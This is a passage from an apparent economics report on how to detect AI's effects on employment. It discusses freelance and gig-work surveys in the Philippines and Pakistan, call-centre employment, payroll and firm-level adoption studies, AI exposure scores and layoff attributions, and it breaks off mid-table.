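The Philippine survey is frequent, but its sample is small. The Philippine Statistics Authority's *Technical Notes on the August 2024 LFS* lists a sample of 11,149 households, so each represents roughly 2,400 others. If the country had 400,000 online freelancers, about 170 would be in the sample, and if a tenth lost all their clients, about 17 people would change their answers. In most months the survey would not identify them as online freelancers anyway.

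The two Philippine estimates of platform work are not comparable. Esquivias, Guillen and colleagues, in *Initiatives to Measure the Size of Gig Workers and Online-related Occupations*, first identified people with short-term or seasonal jobs, or whose employers changed from day to day or week to week. They found 9.9 million, of whom 1.7 million used an online platform or mobile app in their work. Jandoc, Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *Profiling Platform Workers in the Philippines*, counted anyone who had used an online platform for paid tasks in the past two years, so someone who lost her last client in the summer of 2023 would still have been counted in March 2025. About 5 percent of these platform workers were in public administration, which suggests the count also includes some ordinary employees who use online systems.

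Newer figures have been slow to replace the old ones. *Resilient Platform Work PH Launches Report on Philippine Platform Labor* (Resilient Platform Work Philippines, 2026) still puts the number of platform workers at 1.7 million, the same figure as five years earlier. The Philippine Statistics Authority added questions on informal work to its April 2026 survey to fill what *Conduct of the April 2026 Labor Force Survey* (Leyte Samar Daily News, 2026) calls a data gap.

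Pakistan's survey has a larger sample and a much clearer reference period, the seven days before the interview, according to INP-WealthPK. However, the latest survey came four years after the previous one, and Dawn's *1.4m more jobless in four years* notes that it was the first to estimate gig work. A Pakistani who began writing for foreign clients in late 2021 and lost them all in 2023 would not appear as a freelancer in either survey.

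"Gig work" in Pakistan also includes a lot of local work. The largest group in Gallup Pakistan's *Gig Work in Pakistan* (2026) is about 425,000 people who teach or tutor. Gallup Pakistan's *Pakistan's Gig Economy* (2026) puts trading and reselling at 17 percent of the total and transport at 16 percent. The survey records detailed occupations and wages, but its sample includes too few people in most kinds of online work to track them. Suhaib's *Measuring Digital Platforms Workers* (2026) reports 9,177 graphic and multimedia designers and 840 systems administrators. Since each household in the sample represents about 700, the figure for designers probably comes from about 13 people and the figure for administrators from one.

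### When the client is in another country

Suppose an American retailer pays a copywriter in Manila $600 a month for product descriptions, then starts using AI and stops ordering. American surveys would miss her lost work because nobody in the United States has lost a job. The retailer would generally not have filed a 1099 for her, because she is a foreigner working abroad. Its payment records would show the drop in spending, but if it paid through a marketplace, they might not show where she lives. The European Union's reporting rules for platforms would cover her only if she lived in the EU.

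The Philippine survey leaves out Filipinos who work overseas but includes those who work from home for overseas clients. If a woman lost her American client to AI and became unemployed, the survey would record the lost job, but its regular questions would not show that the client was American or that AI had replaced her. If she had another client or started selling food, the survey would still count her as employed.

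The Philippines also loses leverage, because it loses income it could have taxed, while the retailer's savings and the AI company's revenue arise mainly elsewhere. A country could therefore lose economic influence to AI even if its own firms and government hardly used it.

### How many people work online

The UN Development Programme's figure of 435 million gig workers is the top of a range. The World Bank's *Working Without Borders* (2023) estimated that 154 million to 435 million people do online gig work, or 4.4 to 12.5 percent of the global labour force. For the lower figure, researchers estimated the number of registered workers from data on platforms' websites and from web traffic. The higher figure comes from a survey in 17 countries.

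Most of the difference comes from whether the estimates include occasional workers. The survey implies 132.5 million "main" gig workers, so the other 300 million or so do gigs on the side. Main gig workers either work 10 to 19 hours a week and earn more than half their income from gigs, or work 20 hours or more and earn more than a quarter. "Marginal" workers do gigs for less than ten hours a week and earn less than a quarter of their income from them. The lower estimate also leaves out China, according to the World Bank.

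Neither estimate shows a trend. An earlier study put the number at 48 million in 2013, but it used data from five leading platforms, while the World Bank searched much more widely for regional ones, so the figures are not directly comparable. Registered accounts are also a poor way to detect losses, because a freelancer can stay registered for years after her last job.

Demand was easier to follow for a while. Researchers began counting new projects on five English-language platforms for the Online Labour Index in 2016, and added some Russian- and Spanish-language platforms in 2020. The Online Labour Observatory's *Decoding the Online Labour Index (2016–2024)* describes this series as reasonably comparable over time, especially from 2021. That would have made it useful for studying the first effects of ChatGPT, but the index stopped in September 2024 because the researchers lost access to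 the data. No similar public index appears to have replaced it.

The index was much weaker on where freelancers lived. The Observatory describes its data on workers as a proof of concept and warns that apparent shifts between countries probably reflect inconsistent data collection. Clients and workers are often in different countries. Low- and middle-income countries account for 40 percent of traffic to gig platforms, while rich countries dominate demand, according to Fast Company. A fall in job posts by American clients could therefore show that freelancers were losing work, but not which countries they lived in.

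### Call centres

The evidence on call centres seems to conflict, even though they should be easier to measure because they employ people formally and in large numbers. In October 2026, Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* reported that worldwide employment was 5.3 percent below its December 2023 peak. Revelio estimates employment largely from online professional profiles. Of its 70 quarterly readings since 2009, only the latest eight were lower than a year earlier. By contrast, *AI remains helpful to contact centers* (Ayeng, 2026) reports that the Philippine industry association counted 1.68 million workers in 2025, up from 1.62 million the year before.

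Both can be true if companies are automating and moving work abroad at the same time. Suppose a bank has 100 agents in Ohio and 100 in Manila. With AI it needs only 180 people, so it cuts 40 jobs in Ohio and adds 20 in Manila. Its total employment falls by 10 percent, while its employment in Manila grows by 20 percent. Revelio Labs found that the decline did begin in high-income countries. AI may also encourage the move abroad. The economist Emma Harrington, quoted in Fortune, argues that countries can trade labour more easily when AI makes language less of a barrier.

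Relocation alone doesn't explain a fall in the global total, because a job that moves from Ohio to Manila still exists. Automation is a plausible explanation, and the timing fits the spread of chatbots, but customers may also have been relying more on websites and apps that don't need AI.

The two counts also cover different jobs. The Philippine figure includes accounting, human resources and other business services, so call-centre jobs could have fallen while the total grew. However, this may not fully explain the conflict. Revelio found that call-centre employment had also stalled or declined in middle-income countries, after moving in line with other office work until ChatGPT's release. The Philippines is a middle-income country with one of the world's largest call-centre industries. If Revelio's figures for the Philippines fell in 2025 too, either the extra jobs were in other business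 services or one of the counts is wrong. Online profiles could miss many agents, while the association has a reason to reassure clients and recruits, and its president said the growth "counters the common notion" that AI displaces workers.

Employment can grow even if AI displaces some workers. The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026) points out that hiring might have been stronger without automation. It cites a study in which AI helped support workers resolve 15 percent more issues an hour. At that rate, a firm handling the same number of issues would need about 13 percent fewer people, so demand would have to grow by 15 percent to keep everyone employed. The Philippine association's revenue figures give little sign of a productivity gain that large. From 2024 to 2025, revenue grew by 6.9 percent and employment by 3.7 percent, so revenue per worker rose by only about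 3 percent before adjusting for inflation. But revenue per worker would understate the productivity gain if firms passed their savings on to clients through lower prices.

The wider Philippine outsourcing industry has lowered its expectations. It had about 1.9 million workers in 2025 and once aimed for 2.5 million by 2028, but its best case is now 2.14 million. The Straits Times calculates that reaching this would take growth of roughly 4 percent a year, close to the 2025 rate. The industry forecasts only 2.6 percent for 2026, however, so it would have to grow by about 5 percent in both 2027 and 2028. AI may be one reason for caution, and American proposals to discourage offshoring are another. About 75 percent of the industry's clients are in the United States, according to Manila Bulletin's *AI threatens call center jobs despite Philippines' global success* (2025).

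A count of jobs also misses whether people who leave move to better or worse jobs, since they are still employed either way. In middle-income countries, Revelio found that half of the call-centre workers who change roles go into other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay. Only 10.8 percent move into technical support, software or similar roles, where median pay is 7 to 13 percent higher.

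### Is informal work exposed to AI?

Most informal workers farm, drive, cook, build or sell things in person, and language models can do little of that work. In the Philippines, nearly 14 million people were self-employed without employees in May 2025, while platforms provided work for perhaps 1.5 to 1.7 million, according to Newsbytes.PH. According to an ILO working paper that Revelio cites, the jobs most exposed to automation make up a small share of employment in lower-income countries.

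This is a good reason not to expect mass job losses across the informal economy soon, but it also makes total informal employment a very poor indicator of AI's effects. If a million online freelancers lost all their work, they would make up about 0.05 percent of the world's informal workers.

The argument is much weaker for people who work online. Jandoc and colleagues found that 20 percent of Philippine platform workers were professionals and 21 percent were clerical staff, compared with 4.6 and 7.2 percent of other workers. Nearly 70 percent of platform workers had higher education, and about half did digital work from home. The researchers also found that platform work was less routine than other work, but that alone no longer makes it safe. Economists developed measures of routine work to study earlier computers, which needed exact instructions, whereas language models can write an advertisement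 or answer an unusual complaint.

AI could also affect manual workers indirectly. Suppose 100,000 call-centre agents who earn $400 a month lose their jobs, and all of them start driving or selling food for $200. Together they lose $20 million a month, and their competition may reduce the earnings of people who already did this work. Employment stays the same and informal employment rises. Unemployment is a less useful warning in poorer countries than in the United States, because few people in poorer countries can afford to look for work without an income. The ILO expects global unemployment of 4.9 percent in 2026, yet UN News reports that nearly 300 million people with jobs live on less than $3 a day.

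## Whether freelance losses come before payroll losses

A fall in orders for freelance copywriters is a warning for other workers only if similar losses later reach people on payrolls. The main reason to expect this is that a firm can drop a freelancer at almost no cost, while dismissing an employee takes time and money. This argument predicts that freelancers will lose work before existing employees do. It does not predict that they will lose work before firms cut hiring, because leaving a job unfilled also costs almost nothing. If a publisher does not replace a junior designer who leaves, for example, it pays no severance and breaks no contract.

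### Young workers in payroll records

The best-known evidence on hiring comes from ADP, a company that runs payrolls for about one in six American workers. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) summarise the August 2026 version of *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, which uses ADP's records through June 2026. They sort occupations into five groups by exposure to AI.

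Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 percent in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. If both sets of occupations had started with 100 young workers, the more exposed set would now have 89, which is 19 percent fewer than the 110 in the other set. That 19 percent is the study's headline figure, which was 15 percent with data up to July 2025.

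Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues find no widespread job losses across the economy. The gap comes mainly from firms hiring fewer young people, and much less from young people leaving or losing jobs. Base pay, which excludes bonuses and shares, has changed little.

About half of the 19 percent figure reflects growth in less exposed jobs, so it does not mean that 19 percent of young workers in exposed jobs lost them. Some of that growth may be the same loss counted twice. Suppose exposed and less exposed occupations each employ 1,000 young people, and 50 who would have gone into marketing become care workers instead. Exposed employment falls to 950 and less exposed employment rises to 1,050, a gap of about 10 percent, although the total number of young people with jobs is unchanged.

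The new version also distinguishes codified knowledge, learned from textbooks and written procedures, from tacit knowledge, learned through practice. Employment fell among young workers in occupations that rely on codified knowledge, and rose among experienced workers in occupations that rely on tacit knowledge. Much of what freelancers sell online, such as a standard product description, also requires little tacit knowledge of the client's business. Junior employees and freelancers may therefore be vulnerable for the same reason, and if so, it isn't obvious why one group would lose work long before the other.

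### Criticisms of the payroll study

Brynjolfsson and colleagues have good replies to the common objection that technology firms hired too many people during the pandemic and then stopped when interest rates rose. The gap remains when they exclude technology firms and computer occupations, and when they control for exposure to interest rates and for remote work. It also kept widening long after interest rates peaked. By November 2022, exposed young workers were already back to roughly their pre-pandemic position relative to others, so the end of a temporary boom doesn't fully explain the later fall.

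They acknowledge that their answers to some other objections are weaker. The gap shrinks when they control for education. Exposed jobs tend to require degrees, so anything else that hurt graduates' job prospects could look like an effect of AI. For the same reason, controlling for education could also remove part of a real effect. Some of the trends began before generative AI was in wide use. The gap is also larger in the ADP sample than in national surveys, mostly because of differences in education, health care and public administration.

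The most worrying problem is that the estimates accounting for changes in each firm's overall hiring became more dependent on technical choices after the researchers improved their data processing, though they still pointed the same way. These estimates matter because they compare exposed and unexposed young workers at the same employer, so a firm's general troubles cannot produce the result.

Outside evidence is mixed. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab cites Tucker (2026), who found that hiring of young workers fell in industries exposed to AI immediately after ChatGPT's release, though part of the decline may have begun earlier. It also cites Johnston and Makridis (2026), who found that employment grew in more exposed sectors up to 2024. In Denmark, early-career employment fell no faster at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than at others.

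So firms are probably hiring fewer young people for jobs exposed to AI, and AI may well be part of the reason. If it is, its effect on hiring began too soon after ChatGPT's release for freelance losses to have come several years earlier.

### Firms that spend heavily on AI

ADP's records do not show which employers use AI. *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs* (Kharazian, Simon and Stevens, 2026) identifies firms that do from Ramp's payment records, which it links to monthly staff numbers from Revelio Labs. The data cover 21,559 US firms from January 2021 to February 2026. The study counts a firm as adopting AI in the first of three consecutive months in which it pays AI vendors at least $100, and 5,633 firms met this definition.

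The researchers split adopters by how much they spent per employee in those three months. Heavy spenders, roughly the top third, averaged $33.67 per employee a month, and light spenders averaged $2.78. The researchers compared each adopter with firms in the same spending group that had not yet adopted AI but later did. They didn't use firms that never adopted AI as the comparison because adopters were growing faster to begin with.

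Over the 24 months after adoption, heavy spenders had on average 10.2 percent more staff than this comparison implies, and 12.0 percent more entry-level staff. The difference in total staff was about 2 percent after three months and 32 percent after eighteen. Light spenders showed no detectable change in either total or entry-level staff.

The weak point is that firms may adopt AI just as they raise money to hire. About a third of adopters had venture capital, compared with a tenth of other firms. Suppose two similar startups grow at the same rate until one raises $10 million in March. In April it buys AI coding tools and starts hiring. The other raises its money a year later and does the same. Their identical growth before March doesn't reveal the difference in funding, so the comparison attributes to AI the hiring that the investors paid for.

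The heavy spenders and comparison firms were imperfectly matched even before adoption. Their total headcounts differed significantly in three of the 11 earlier months that the researchers checked. Chance would produce fewer than one such difference on average. The gains were statistically significant only in the information sector, which includes software, internet and media companies.

Kharazian and colleagues go too far when they write that their results "counter predictions that AI adoption will lead to broad job loss". A firm that uses AI well may grow by taking customers from rivals, and this study would not count the rivals' job losses as an effect of that firm's AI use. They also advise young people choosing between similar employers to pick the one that uses AI. That could be good advice even if AI did not cause the growth, since growing firms need more people.

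The heavy spenders are also small, with an average of 27 employees before adoption, compared with 193 at light spenders. Heavy spenders employed about 44,000 people in total and light spenders about 770,000, so a 10 percent gain at heavy spenders is only about 4,500 jobs. For light spenders, the margin of error runs from a loss of nearly 4 percent of staff to a gain of about 2.5 percent. Entry-level workers' share of staff fell by half a percentage point at light spenders, a small but statistically significant change in the direction expected from the ADP study.

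The two studies also define junior workers differently. The ADP study counts people aged 22 to 25, while the Revelio study counts people of any age in the two lowest of seven seniority levels. A firm that hires an experienced 30-year-old for a junior sales job adds to the second count but not the first. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Entry-level work didn't disappear, PwC finds with 'seniorization.'*, describes employers asking for more in entry-level roles, which puts these jobs out of reach for many beginners. If that is common, entry-level headcount could rise while young people find it harder to get hired.

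### Three explanations for the same payments

Stevens's earlier study of Ramp's records found that firms that relied on freelance marketplaces spent less on them and more on AI. Neither that study nor the headcount study, which he co-wrote, tests whether the firms that cut freelance spending were the ones that hired employees.

Freelancers may lose work before employees do. A firm tries AI on work it buys from outside, learns what AI can do, and later needs fewer employees for similar work. Alternatively, firms may adjust freelance spending independently of payroll. A staff designer does many things besides drawing logos, and with AI she might also draw the logos her employer used to buy from a freelancer, which would make her own job safer. It is also possible that the firms adopting AI are growing, and that growth explains why they use fewer freelancers. A startup often begins with freelancers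 and replaces them with permanent staff once it can afford to, whether or not it buys AI.

These explanations lead to different predictions about a firm that stops buying freelance design:

| Explanation | What happens to its design staff | What a fall in freelance spending tells other workers |
|---|---|---|
| Freelancers go first | The firm later hires fewer designers and may eventually dismiss some | Similar losses may reach them |
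| Freelancers are a separate margin | Their number holds steady or grows | Very little |
| Growing firms adopt AI | The firm was already hiring designers to replace freelancers | Very little, because it reflects the firm's growth |

The headcount study offers some evidence against the idea that freelancers go first. Marketing staff do similar work to freelance copywriters, and customer service is among the most exposed occupations. At heavy spenders, marketing headcount was 5.7 percent higher after adoption and customer service headcount was 6.3 percent higher, although the marketing figure is only marginally significant. If cuts to freelancers usually led to cuts in similar staff within two years, these numbers would probably be lower. But rapid growth could hide a fall in the number of marketers a firm needs for a given amount of business, and many of these firms adopted AI when it was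 much less capable. Growth and early freelance losses could also both have occurred.

### The missing white-collar jobs

A larger estimate of payroll losses, from *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*, is 1.5 million white-collar jobs that employers never created. The Burning Glass Institute published the study in November 2026 with RAISE US, a group that former Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo co-founded. As Irwin and Brown explain, the study extended the growth trend of 2005 to 2019 to get about 33.4 million white-collar jobs, compared with an actual number of about 31.9 million. Also, in industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of job advertisements was 3 to 8 percent below its average since 2021, while it hardly changed in the wider economy.

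The researchers give caveats about interest rates and the pandemic hiring boom, but the choice of baseline also matters a great deal. In *Three Million Missing Jobs*, Levanon, the Burning Glass Institute's chief economist, used the trend from 2015 to 2019 and got a figure twice as large. His set of industries seems to be somewhat wider, but small differences in growth rates also add up. For example, 30 million jobs would become 32.2 million after seven years of 1 percent annual growth, or 34.5 million at 2 percent. If the actual number were 31 million, the shortfall would be 1.2 million jobs at the lower rate and 3.5 million at the higher one.

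Levanon argues that the causes of the gap are not temporary, because the gap is widening rather than narrowing. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because his trend line rises by roughly 700,000 jobs a year, so the gap widens whenever employment is flat, whatever the reason. His argument from the sectors' output is better. Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026) reports that these industries kept growing while their employment shrank, so they did not stop hiring merely because they had less business. They might have used AI, cut waste or moved work abroad. They might also have hired contractors, whom the payroll figures mostly leave out, in which case some of the missing jobs would have become freelance work.

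The published totals do not show freelancers losing work first. According to that article, employment in these white-collar industries peaked in November 2022, the month of ChatGPT's release. Axios' *White-collar jobs are under pressure, but the labor market is fine* (2026) puts the peak in April 2023. Either date is too early for AI to explain why growth stopped, though AI could explain why it has not resumed. Upwork, the largest freelance platform, was still reporting growth in client spending in late 2025, more than two years after either peak. Among the freelance figures, only the detailed ones on writing and coding posts fell early, at about the same time as hiring of young workers.

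### Why unemployment barely registers a job nobody advertised

Someone who is laid off can tell a survey interviewer which job she lost, but nobody can report losing a job that a firm decided not to advertise. Suppose an accounting firm loses 20 people a year to retirement and other employers, and normally hires 20 graduates to replace them. If it hires only 10 a year, after three years it has 30 fewer staff without having dismissed anyone, and the 30 graduates it would have hired don't know it would have hired them.

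Most of them will do something else. One stays at university, and another takes an office job at a hospital, which then turns down an applicant without a degree. If that applicant ends up unemployed, the household survey records it, but the applicant never worked in accounting and may have no connection with AI.

A shortfall in jobs that builds up slowly is also hard to detect. Spread over the three and a half years since April 2023, 1.5 million missing jobs come to about 35,000 a month, far too few for the household survey to pick up in any one month. If a fifth of the people who would have held those jobs were unemployed now, the national unemployment rate would be less than 0.2 percentage points higher.

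National figures can hide even outright job losses. Axios points out that US manufacturing lost 3 million jobs, or 18 percent, between 2000 and 2006, yet unemployment averaged only 4.6 percent in 2006. White-collar industries provide about 22 percent of American jobs, so growth elsewhere can also hide their losses. Employment figures by industry show such a decline, and hiring rates may show it sooner. The household survey can measure some hiring, but a payroll company has far more data on each age group.

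### Data that could settle the order

To learn which losses come first, researchers would need to follow freelance spending, hiring and dismissals at the same firms, separately for each type of work, starting before 2022. They could then estimate:

$$h_{i,k,t+L} = \alpha_{i,k} + \gamma_{i,t} + \theta_{k,t} + \beta_L f_{i,k,t} + \varepsilon_{i,k,t}$$

$f_{i,k,t}$ is what firm $i$ spends on freelance work of type $k$ in month $t$, and $h_{i,k,t+L}$ is the number of employees it hires for that type of work $L$ months later. The other terms work as in Stevens's model, except that $\alpha_{i,k}$ is separate for each type of work, $\gamma_{i,t}$ absorbs anything that affects a whole firm in a given month, such as new funding, and $\theta_{k,t}$ absorbs anything that affects one type of work at every firm.

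If freelancers lose work before employees do, $\beta_L$ should be positive at lags of perhaps six months to two years, because firms that cut freelance design would later hire fewer designers. If employees take over the freelancers' work, $\beta_L$ should be negative. If $\beta_L$ is positive only at a lag of zero, both kinds of work fall together and freelance spending gives no early warning. Researchers should also test whether a fall in hiring predicts later cuts to freelancers.

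The type of work matters in judging whether a freelance cut was an early sign of payroll losses. Suppose a publisher cuts its spending on freelance design from $10,000 to $2,000 a month but keeps buying the same amount of freelance copy-editing. If it then hires fewer people in every department, the cause is probably a tight budget. If it hires fewer designers but as many copy-editors as before, the freelance cut was an early sign of the drop in design hiring.

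The test is limited because $\theta_{k,t}$ also removes any effect of AI that reaches all firms at once. Researchers could therefore also rank types of freelance work by how far job posts fell in 2023, then check whether ADP's records show larger falls in hiring from 2024 onwards for the occupations that match the types where posts fell most. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab already publishes regular figures from these records and suggests that some groups of employees could be a leading indicator for the wider economy. If hiring of young employees fell as early as freelance posts did, it would be the better warning because it covers a much larger part of the workforce.

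Ramp could start the firm-level test soon, because it has already linked its payments to Revelio's staff numbers and would only have to add spending on freelance marketplaces. However, a card payment to Fiverr may not reveal what the firm bought. Matching Upwork's records to a payroll company's would be better, if both companies agreed, because Upwork has records of both the client and the type of work. The IRS holds contractor and wage forms from the same employers. These forms include payments to freelancers outside the platforms, but they are annual and do not identify occupations.

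Any such study would also have to track firms that shrink or close. Kharazian and colleagues use only months in which a firm has at least five employees and spends at least $5,000 through Ramp. A small design agency that lost its clients to AI could fall below either limit and drop out of the data just as its staff lost their jobs.

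## Whether a change in work can be traced to AI

A fall in freelance spending or hiring is a warning about AI only if AI caused it. Suppose researchers watch 100 kinds of work, and AI is replacing people in 10 of them. Their indicator falls in 8 of those 10, but also in 18 of the other 90 because of a weak economy, new tariffs or clients moving work abroad. Then 18 of the 26 falls are false alarms. Researchers usually try to identify AI's part by comparing occupations, comparing firms, or asking employers why they cut jobs.

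### Comparing occupations by exposure

If AI is reducing the work available to people, the most exposed occupations should have done worse than the rest since 2022. Whether they have depends on which occupations count as exposed, and researchers have many scores to choose from. Gimbel and co-authors (2026) compared seven scores and warned against relying on any single one. Their example, cited by Kharazian and colleagues, is computer programmers, who are in the 99th percentile of exposure on one score and the 88th on another.

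Programmers would be in the most exposed fifth either way, but the problem matters more for occupations near the cut-off. An occupation that falls from the 82nd percentile to the 78th moves from the exposed group into the comparison group. Exposure is also an imperfect guide to who uses AI. Bick and colleagues found that it explains some, but far from all, of the variation in adoption, and that in most occupations fewer than half of workers use generative AI.

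Many exposure scores rely on a language model's judgement of which tasks AI can do. Yin, Vu and Persico (2026), in *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, had three leading models apply the same rubric to identical tasks, and average exposure differed by a factor of 3.6. The difference would matter little if the models ranked tasks in the same order, but agreement between them was as low as 57 percent. Depending on the model, the estimated effect on individual workers varied by a factor of 2.4, and a county-level estimate changed from a significant loss to an insignificant gain.

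Eckhardt and Goldschlag's results were less fragile and broadly held across five measures. But the choice of measure can be expensive. In a hypothetical example from Yin and Ogut, a $10 billion retraining fund that follows a ranking based on chatbot use would spend 39 percent of its money on occupations that do not count as exposed once the ranking is adjusted to match the workforce.

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* (2026) sorts 831 occupations into four groups, from low to very high exposure. It draws on three sources that estimate what AI could do and two that record use of Claude and Copilot. Using five sources should reduce the effect of any one odd score, but not the effect of faults the sources share. All five treat an occupation as a set of independent tasks, and most leave out image and video generation. An illustrator could therefore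 get a low rating even though she competes directly with image generators. The three estimates of what AI could do also assume AI no more capable than it was in mid-2023.

The categories are relative, so the top group may not grow even if AI becomes much better at every job. They also don't show whether employment in an occupation will grow or shrink. TechInformed, a technology news site, reports that the top group contains 206 occupations, including customer service representatives and web developers. The Bureau expects employment to fall by 5 percent for customer service representatives and to grow by nearly 4 percent for web developers by 2035.

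Two recent comparisons show how much the result depends on which occupations are counted as exposed to AI. Bloomberg Tax's *US Is Starting to See Heavy Job Losses* (2026) reports that employment in 18 occupations the Bureau had flagged as exposed fell by 0.2 percent in the year to May 2025, while total employment rose by 0.8 percent. These occupations provide about 10 million jobs, so they would have had roughly 100,000 more if they had kept pace with total employment. But *Rethinking Automation Risk* (Broady, Dunson and Barr, 2026) found that jobs with high AI applicability, judged from Copilot use, grew between 2019 and 2024. Over the same years, jobs that a 2017 study had rated at high risk of computerisation did worse than low-risk jobs.

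Even with a perfect exposure score, comparing exposed and unexposed occupations can mislead, because AI can create jobs in the unexposed group. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports a Goldman Sachs estimate that construction work exposed to data centres has grown by 319,000 jobs more than the wider construction trend since 2022. When an electrician gets a job wiring a data centre, AI has widened the gap between the two groups without replacing or otherwise harming any exposed worker.

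### Comparing firms by adoption

Researchers can compare firms that employ the same kinds of people but differ in whether they use AI, such as two publishers. This avoids the need to rank occupations, but researchers first have to find out which firms use AI, and survey results on this vary widely.

*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found that 18 percent of US firms used AI in at least one business function between November 2025 and January 2026, or 32 percent when weighted by employment. *Firm Data on AI*, by Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, put AI use at 69 percent, based on a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia. A Federal Reserve note (2026) put it at about 78 percent, weighted by employment, based on a November 2025 survey of US executives.

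Firms with 250 or more employees make up 0.9 percent of US firms but 56.2 percent of employment, and they tend to adopt AI earlier. TechInformed says this helps reconcile the 18 percent and 78 percent figures, but weighting the Census figure by employment closes only 14 points of the 60-point gap. Firm size can't account for the rest, because even very large firms in information, finance and professional services reach only 50 to 60 percent in the Census data.

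The rest probably comes from differences in the surveys' questions and respondents. Executives may count any AI use they know of anywhere in the company. In the US executive survey, 54 percent of firms, again weighted by employment, used language models, so nearly a third of the adoption it recorded involved only other kinds of AI. Executives interested in AI may also be more willing to answer questions about it, and the Census survey has its own nonresponse problems.

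A change in a survey's wording can also look like a change in the economy. *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (Grundy and Breaux, 2026) reports that the Census Bureau revised its main AI questions on 17 November 2025. The questions used to cover AI in producing goods or services, and now cover AI in any business function. A manufacturer that used a chatbot only to write job advertisements could have answered no before the change and yes afterwards. A researcher who overlooked the revision would date the manufacturer's adoption of AI to that month and look for job losses at the wrong time. The adoption rate under the new wording has since reached 25 percent, so adoption seems to be growing.

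Both narrow and broad definitions of AI use can lead to underestimates of its effect on jobs. Suppose 40 of 100 similar firms use AI and each cuts 5 percent of its staff as a result, but a survey identifies only 18 of them. The other 82 firms include the 22 users the survey missed, so they cut 1.3 percent of staff on average, and comparing the two groups gives an estimated effect of 3.7 percent instead of 5. A broad definition would find all 40 but might add many firms that barely use AI. If only a fifth of recorded adopters used AI heavily enough to cut 5 percent of staff, and the rest cut none, the average effect would be 1 percent. Light use seems to be common. In the Census data, 57 percent of adopters use AI in three or fewer functions, and Yotzov and colleagues found that nine in ten executives reported no effect on employment or productivity over the past three years.

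Firms also choose whether to adopt AI. Ramp's adopters were already growing faster than other firms, but elsewhere a struggling firm may buy AI to cut costs, and comparing it with non-adopters would then wrongly attribute to AI layoffs that were coming anyway. Goldman now finds that industries with higher adoption have had higher unemployment and, outside manufacturing, weaker payroll growth, a relationship it calls statistically significant. A year earlier, according to Fortune (2025), it had found no economy-wide relationship between AI exposure and labour-market outcomes. The newer result deserves attention, but adoption is highest in computing and publishing, which may differ from other industries in many ways besides their use of AI.

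### Asking employers about layoffs

Goldman counted 208,000 announced layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026. That is about 5,000 a month, and the total equals 0.13 percent of US workers. The count leaves out layoffs for which the company did not name AI as the reason, as well as jobs that firms stopped filling. Using its own model, Goldman estimated that as of June 2026 AI was causing a net loss of about 11,000 jobs a month in affected industries, roughly twice the average rate of the announced layoffs.

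Monthly counts of job cuts attributed to AI are too erratic to track what AI can do. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that counts announced job cuts, found that employers blamed AI for a record 38,579 cuts in May 2026, about 40 percent of that month's total, but only 1,265 in October. That 97 percent drop does not reflect a fall in AI's ability to replace people. A few large announcements can dominate a month, and companies may copy the reasons other companies give. Market and economic conditions have now overtaken AI as the most common reason given for cuts in 2026.

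Companies have motives to exaggerate AI's role in layoffs. Investors may prefer to hear that a company is becoming more efficient than that its sales are weak or it hired too many people. A company that sells AI can present its own layoffs as proof that the product works. Journalists can exaggerate too. Fortune (2025) included Amazon's cuts among AI-linked layoffs, although Amazon's chief executive had said they were "not even really AI-driven, not right now at least". The same list included 600 job cuts at Meta, but these were in the company's AI division, so the workers had presumably been helping to build AI.

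When a company says it cut jobs "because of AI", it can also mean that it needs the money for AI. According to Lichtenberg, Andy Challenger of Challenger, Gray & Christmas has argued that the budget for the roles being cut is going to AI, whether or not AI replaces the jobs. If a company dismisses 500 people to pay for chips, AI is the reason, but this doesn't show that AI can do their work.

Other companies have reasons not to mention AI when they cut jobs. Blaming it can bring bad publicity, alarm the remaining staff and attract politicians' attention. A manager may also not know whether AI was the cause. If a team of ten shrinks to seven after a fall in sales, and AI makes it possible to manage with seven, both contributed.

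The federal WARN Act requires larger employers to give advance notice of mass layoffs, and New York asks about AI on its version of the notice. Employers have less reason to boast about AI on a government form than in a press release, but they also have little to gain from disclosing its role in layoffs, since reporters might find the answer. Few positive answers would therefore be weak evidence that AI had caused few layoffs. Beech points out that WARN data leave out smaller employers, remote workers and independent contractors, and that states do not share the data with the federal government.

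### Interest rates, pandemic hiring and offshoring

ChatGPT appeared just as interest rates were rising and technology companies were starting to reverse their pandemic hiring, but each of these should affect employment differently. Higher rates should most hurt firms that depend on borrowing or outside investors, and should also affect their employees in jobs less exposed to AI. A reversal of pandemic hiring should be largest at firms that grew most in 2020 and 2021, and should end once their employment returns to its earlier trend. ADP's payroll records don't fit either pattern well.

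Offshoring is harder to rule out because it affects much of the same work. If someone in Manila can do a job over the internet, the job probably consists largely of text, code or conversation, which language models also handle well. An exposure score can therefore also measure how easily a job can move abroad. The largest losses that Bloomberg Tax reported were among customer service representatives, whose work employers have both automated and offshored. American employment data alone cannot separate the effects of automation from those of offshoring.

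Built In's *The Job Market Might Be a Mess, But Don't Blame AI* (2025) mentions other possible causes, including tariffs, immigration policy and the number of graduates. More graduates competing for the same jobs can raise youth unemployment even if firms hire as many people as before. Counting hires as well as unemployed graduates would help detect this.

A recession would make it even harder to trace job losses to AI. In *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*, Lichtenberg (2026) reports Goldman's finding that firms have historically saved automation layoffs for downturns. Suppose an insurer could already replace 50 clerks with AI but waits for a recession to dismiss them. A study that adjusted for the recession would also remove most of AI's effect. If the insurer still doesn't need the clerks after business recovers, that is better evidence that AI replaced them, but it comes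 years too late to be an early warning.

### Studies that could separate the causes

Combining the comparisons between occupations and firms would remove many of the rival explanations. Suppose employment changes like this over two years:

| | Exposed jobs | Other jobs | Gap |
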